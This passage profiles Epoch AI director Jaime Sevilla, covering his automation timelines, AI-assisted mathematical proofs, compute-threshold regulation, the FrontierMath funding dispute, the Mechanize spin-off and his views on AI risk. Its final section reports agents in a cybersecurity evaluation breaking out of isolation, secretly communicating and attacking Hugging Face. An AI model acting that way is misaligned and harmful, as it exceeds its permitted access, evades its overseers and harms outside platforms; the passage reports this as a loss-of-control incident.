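The correct figure is more useful for judging the later part of the scenario, in which hundreds of millions or even billions of robots are at work by 2038, three years after companies start building them in earnest. An industry the size of the whole car industry would take about a year to make 100 million robots and 11 years to make a billion. To reach 100 million by 2038, companies would have to build an industry of that size almost immediately, and billions look out of reach unless robots can build each other very quickly.

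Edelman objected that carmakers produce only as many cars as people want to buy, whereas demand for a robot that can do any job would be almost unlimited. At $100,000 each, 100 million robots would cost $10 trillion, and she expected companies to work up to that by spending $100 billion, then $1 trillion. She also thought robots could speed up their own manufacture long before they matched the human workforce. Sevilla said robots would have a measurable effect on the wider economy only if they supplied at least as much labour as people do.

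### More researchers, and smarter ones

Even without robots, AI could multiply the number of researchers. Edelman suggested that a thousandfold increase could advance science by a decade or two very quickly. Sevilla found that wild, and Edelman lowered her estimate to perhaps three years on average, with a decade in some fields.

Sevilla questioned how much an experiment can be improved, arguing that a million scientists designing one experiment would soon settle on a good design and gain little from further thought. Edelman answered that they would run a million experiments instead. She accepted that society would already be training many more scientists if the returns were so high, but said that training them and staffing laboratories is expensive, and AI would make both cheaper. Neither had data to settle the matter, and Sevilla admitted that he had no rigorous argument.

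The effects of intelligence beyond the human range are harder still to judge. Sevilla imagined replacing everyone on Earth with the famously gifted mathematician John von Neumann, and guessed that the world would move perhaps twice as fast, but not a hundred times as fast. Edelman agreed. But von Neumann was still human, so the thought experiment is little help in judging AI that is far more capable than any person. Edelman considered this a bigger uncertainty than robots, and Sevilla called it the most compelling reason his forecast might turn out too slow.

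### How his dates compare with others'

Erdil was the most cautious forecaster at Epoch. In March 2025 he said it would take about 30 years to build AI that could do any remote job, down from the 40 years he had given in November 2023. His *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a shorter median of about 20 years for fully automating remote work, or roughly 2045. That is almost the same as Sevilla's median. They sound far apart mainly because Sevilla usually gives his modal forecast.

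Erdil's reasoning starts from Moravec's paradox, which is that computers often struggle with what people find easy. Evolution has improved movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, but has had hardly any time to improve people's ability at chess. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing, as well as better software, to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion, which suggests that evolution never tuned people for the game. AI has advanced quickly in such areas. But Erdil and Barnett noted that Anthropic's Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it had seen countless guides to it. Erdil thought that adapting plans and carrying out simple tasks competently mattered more to the economy than mathematics, and that AI was progressing much more slowly at them.

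Besiroglu thought 2030 was probably too soon for full automation. He expected a 10,000-fold increase in compute to bring AI much closer to doing remote jobs, but pointed out that real work can take weeks or months, while even hard benchmark questions take hours.

At the other extreme, Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's estimate changed their minds. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

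The first milestone covers much less than all cognitive work, so Sevilla could accept it and still expect the rest to take until 2034. The second milestone is close to his own, and the disagreement over it is largely about whether automated researchers can keep making progress without a matching increase in compute.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* found that everyone it tracked who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

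### The predictions so far

Edelman wanted the scenario on record because AI would look impressive in two years even if progress were slow, and people would need something to measure that progress against. After 15 months, several of the predictions for 2030 have already come true or nearly come true.

Sevilla's boldest prediction was that by the end of the decade AI would have done most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians pointing it in the right direction. He suggested the Riemann hypothesis as an example, then added "maybe not that specific one". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude".

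Alpöge and Claude divided the work much as Sevilla had described. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed. It wasn't the first such result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, in September.

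Sevilla had expected this level of mathematical ability from a model trained with about 10^29 FLOP. The largest known data centre in November 2026 would have needed more than six years for a training run of that size, so Claude must have been trained with far less compute. Sevilla's analogy with GPT-2 and GPT-4 therefore led him to underestimate how soon AI would get this good at mathematics. It is less clear whether the analogy also leads to underestimates of progress on other tasks, since Erdil had argued that success in mathematics is little evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work.

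Edelman said she wouldn't be surprised if people had stopped writing code by 2030. Sevilla came to accept that AI would write most code, but expected engineers to review most of it. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though they still need their engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

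The Riemann proof fits poorly with Sevilla's point about review. Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, and mathematicians trust it because programs checked it. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero (2026) says in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Most commercial software has no comparable test for correctness, so companies still have a reason to pay engineers to read the code.

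Sevilla's revenue forecast was more cautious. AI companies' combined revenue was tens of billions of dollars a year and tripling annually, and he thought it could at least double every year until 2030. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone rose by about $36 billion in the first five months of 2026, so the industry is probably well ahead of that pace for now.

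## What Epoch's public work is for, and his views on risk and pace

Sevilla publishes forecasts like these, even ones he calls crude, because governments and companies are already making decisions about AI and he wants them to have evidence to work from. He told AXRP that he hoped people would plan for AI using "facts rather than vibes". Forecasts of timing matter, for example, because whether a policy is feasible depends a lot on when rapid automation begins and how long it takes. A government that is wrong by ten years may choose a plan it has no time to carry out.

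Sevilla told Henshall that Epoch wanted to follow the example of William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change. He credits Nordhaus with giving that field a basis for rigorous study.

### Policymakers and the compute threshold

When Filan asked whose decisions Epoch had changed, Sevilla pointed to policymakers. Governments had become interested in regulating AI and wanted to know what drives it. Training compute suits regulation because it matters a great deal, can be measured, and can be denied to people by governments. Henshall reports that by mid-2024, a Dutch government paper on generative AI and a UK-commissioned report on the safety of advanced AI had both cited Epoch. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, said no other database was as exhaustive and rigorous as Epoch's. Heim helped found Epoch and was still affiliated with it,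 so the citations are better evidence than his praise.

The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold like the one in the 2023 US executive order, but at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Sevilla didn't know how US officials had chosen their number. His "big suspicion" was that they had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had reached but companies might reach within a year.

This is a guess, though the timing fits. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with around 10^25 FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, the largest model would pass 10^26 about 20 months later, a year after the order. But 10^26 is also just the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, and officials could have asked the companies directly.

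President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so its requirements no longer applied by the middle of that year, when Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 was five times the threshold.

A fixed threshold would have needed revising anyway, because more developers cross it as training compute grows. Epoch AI gives this as an example of where it might advise a government, by telling it how many developers a rule would affect and that the threshold must rise to keep the rule narrow. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to a model's ability, since GPT-5 very likely used less of it than GPT-4.5.

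Epoch's estimates are too rough to enforce such a rule, so a regulator needs the companies' own figures. Sevilla told Filan he was "a bit sad" that leading companies had stopped publishing them. He understood that publishing the figures helps competitors, but thought the stakes were high enough that the public should know how much compute it takes to reach a given level of ability.

### What outsiders can see

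Filan asked whether Epoch might understand AI trends better than the AI companies. He had in mind Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, in which people who worked hard at predicting world events did about as well as intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Sevilla agreed to some extent, saying that Epoch looks at "the forest" while companies look at the trees, though he would love more detail about the trees.

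There is some evidence for this. Epoch used a longer list of models to correct OpenAI's figure for how fast training compute was growing. But companies know what their unreleased models can do, and AI progress in mathematics was much faster than Sevilla forecast. Outsiders probably have the advantage on long-run trends in public data, and that advantage shrinks as companies publish less.

### Whether the research speeds up AI

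Many of AXRP's listeners worry that AI could threaten human survival. Filan asked on their behalf whether Epoch's research would help companies build AI faster. Sevilla accepted that it would to some extent, because understanding AI helps people build it. He wasn't too worried, because companies already know most of what Epoch publishes, and the research leaves everyone else better informed and better prepared. He didn't claim to be sure that this benefit outweighed any acceleration.

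The first reason is in tension with his claim that Epoch can see things companies miss, since some of what it publishes must then be new to them. Both could still be true of something like a chart of compute growth, from which a government can learn a lot even if an engineer learns very little. Judging by scale alone, such charts probably speed up AI development only a little, because Epoch is tiny compared with the companies.

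Sevilla conceded more in the June 2025 statement "What is Epoch?", in which Epoch AI says that many of its projects may help advance AI. It lists a mathematics benchmark made with OpenAI, studies of what could slow scaling, and research on scaling laws. The benchmark is a clear exception to his first reason, because OpenAI paid for it and was unlikely to pay for something it already had.

In the statement, Epoch therefore defends the work by its purpose, saying it will take on projects that speed up AI, or slow it down, as long as the main aim is to improve public understanding. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and the organisation is "decidedly neutral". Employees may give their own opinions on policy, but Epoch makes no official recommendations. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* still describes the mission as "neutral to any specific agenda".

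A project has the same effect whatever its purpose, so this kind of neutrality doesn't address the concern that faster AI is dangerous. The argument therefore depends on Sevilla's second reason, that public knowledge does enough good to outweigh the acceleration. That is hard to measure, and his main example of the good, the US order, lasted less than 15 months.

Epoch also sells research to some of the organisations it studies, including Google, and to government agencies. It charges at least as much as commercial consultants and uses the profits to pay for its public data. Sevilla says Epoch prefers clients who make important decisions about AI and projects whose results it can publish. In 2025 it was considering testing companies' models before release, but worried that confidentiality agreements, one of which had already caused trouble, would stop it sharing what it learned.

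### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians to test AI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's connection to the benchmark became public the same day.

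Epoch AI published the terms a month later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. It had the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else.

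Critics said that Epoch had misled the mathematicians, some of whom would have refused to help an AI company. They also objected that, even without training on the questions, OpenAI could run each experimental version of a model on the test and keep the changes that raised the score, while its competitors could not. Because the holdout set was unfinished, nobody could check o3's result on problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

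Epoch AI admitted fault on disclosure. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It had asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch acknowledged that nothing in the contract had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the questions. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and this one wouldn't have ruled out the experimental testing that critics had in mind. An OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used the data to guide o3's development.

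In his June statement, Sevilla said it was a mistake to tell only the contributors who asked, and accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its scores. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access, disclose the funders to every contributor, and name them publicly at release. These promises address the complaints about honesty and fairness, but they didn't change the arrangement for Tier 4, a harder set of problems then in preparation that only OpenAI would be able to see. They also don't help with acceleration, because equal access gives every company the same target.

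Secrecy may also have made FrontierMath less accurate, if outside mathematicians would have caught the errors later reported in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI could learn to use a computer, coordinate with others and carry out long tasks with no clear measure of success. Its goal was to achieve "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. Its founders estimated the market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers.

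Critics saw this as using Epoch's skills for the opposite purpose. Benchmarks and AI training environments both consist of tasks and a way to score them, so people who can build one are well placed to build the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, collected the reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found it "particularly jarring" that people who had built evaluations were using their work on public goods to accelerate AI. Anthony Aguirre respected the founders' work at Epoch, but expected automation to be a huge loss for most people and to contribute to AI running out of control.

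Some people defended the founders. Tao Lin, who had talked to them over several years, said he didn't feel betrayed because they had never seemed opposed to acceleration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers general superintelligence very dangerous, welcomed a company that would automate particular kinds of work rather than build general superintelligence. Ngo replied that the company's product was one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch. He seems right, because almost every job involves coordinating with people and changing plans when something goes wrong.

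Mowshowitz thought the dispute depended mainly on when superintelligence would arrive. The founders didn't expect it before 2045. If they are right, automating ordinary work could bring large benefits long before the danger, but if superintelligence is close, Mechanize leaves less time to prepare. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil now gives about a 20% chance of AI overtaking every human expert before 2029, so the defence that superintelligence is far off looks weaker.

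Sevilla stayed at Epoch. In his June statement, he said that Epoch is "not a company incubator" and that people with different beliefs will naturally leave to act on them. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch might negotiate a fair price if former employees want to make money from work they did there.

Some of the anger came from people who had taken Epoch AI for a safety organisation. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) called Epoch an "artificial intelligence governance institution". The mistake was understandable. Epoch's stated mission when it launched in 2022 was to clarify when and how AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's would be developed, but it also announced close collaboration with an AI governance team and with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety.

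A reader of Epoch AI's statement raised a harder problem for Sevilla's case for publishing, which is that people who know more about AI will, on average, make better decisions. Three of the best-informed people in the field had just made what this reader considered an incredibly bad decision. A single case can't refute a claim about averages, and the founders would say they had decided well. But Aguirre and Besiroglu could agree on every number in Epoch's databases and still disagree about whether anyone should automate all human work, a question better data can't settle.

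Epoch kept its main funder through both disputes. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $13.2 million from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, before 2025 and $34.6 million since, including $22.7 million in October 2026. These grants show that one large donor still values the work, but they are little evidence of whether mathematicians would write questions for Epoch again.

### His own views on risk and pace

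In 2024, Sevilla had no settled view on how fast AI should develop. "Right now I'm just very confused," he told AXRP. Some days he thought society would benefit from going slowly, and on others that it should accept the risk and go faster, perhaps to reach AI good enough to help make AI safe.

He was happier with how short-term risks were being handled. He said governments were doing mostly sensible things and thoughtful people were trying to anticipate the dangers of the next couple of years. He made an exception for loss of control, which he found more complex to think about.

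His position changed in 2025. In January he wrote that he took AI risks seriously and thought they were worth preparing for. In April, during the argument about Mechanize, he wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and that on balance he supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover, and worried more about power ending up in a few hands and people gradually losing their influence. He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff held many others.

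Part of his reasoning was personal. Some of his relatives are old, and whether explosive growth comes in 10 years or 20 might make a big difference to their health. He also said he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead. He would think seriously about it if the wait cut the risk 100-fold, but he didn't expect anyone to face this choice.

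Critics objected that he was putting the people he loves ahead of everyone else, including future generations. He replied that caring more about them is normal and doesn't stop him caring about the wider world. The example is also a poor guide to shorter delays, because his relatives would lose far less from a pause of a year or two than from one of a century. He could reject the 100-year deal and still accept a short pause that made AI somewhat safer.

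The articles he co-wrote in 2026 are about AI companies' profits and the supply of computing power, so it is unclear whether that year's events have changed his mind. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for a slowdown in AI research, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*.

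The break-in was a loss of control, the one risk Sevilla had left out of his favourable judgement in 2024. But it happened within two years of that interview, so loss of control turned out to be a short-term risk too, and OpenAI wasn't ready for it.
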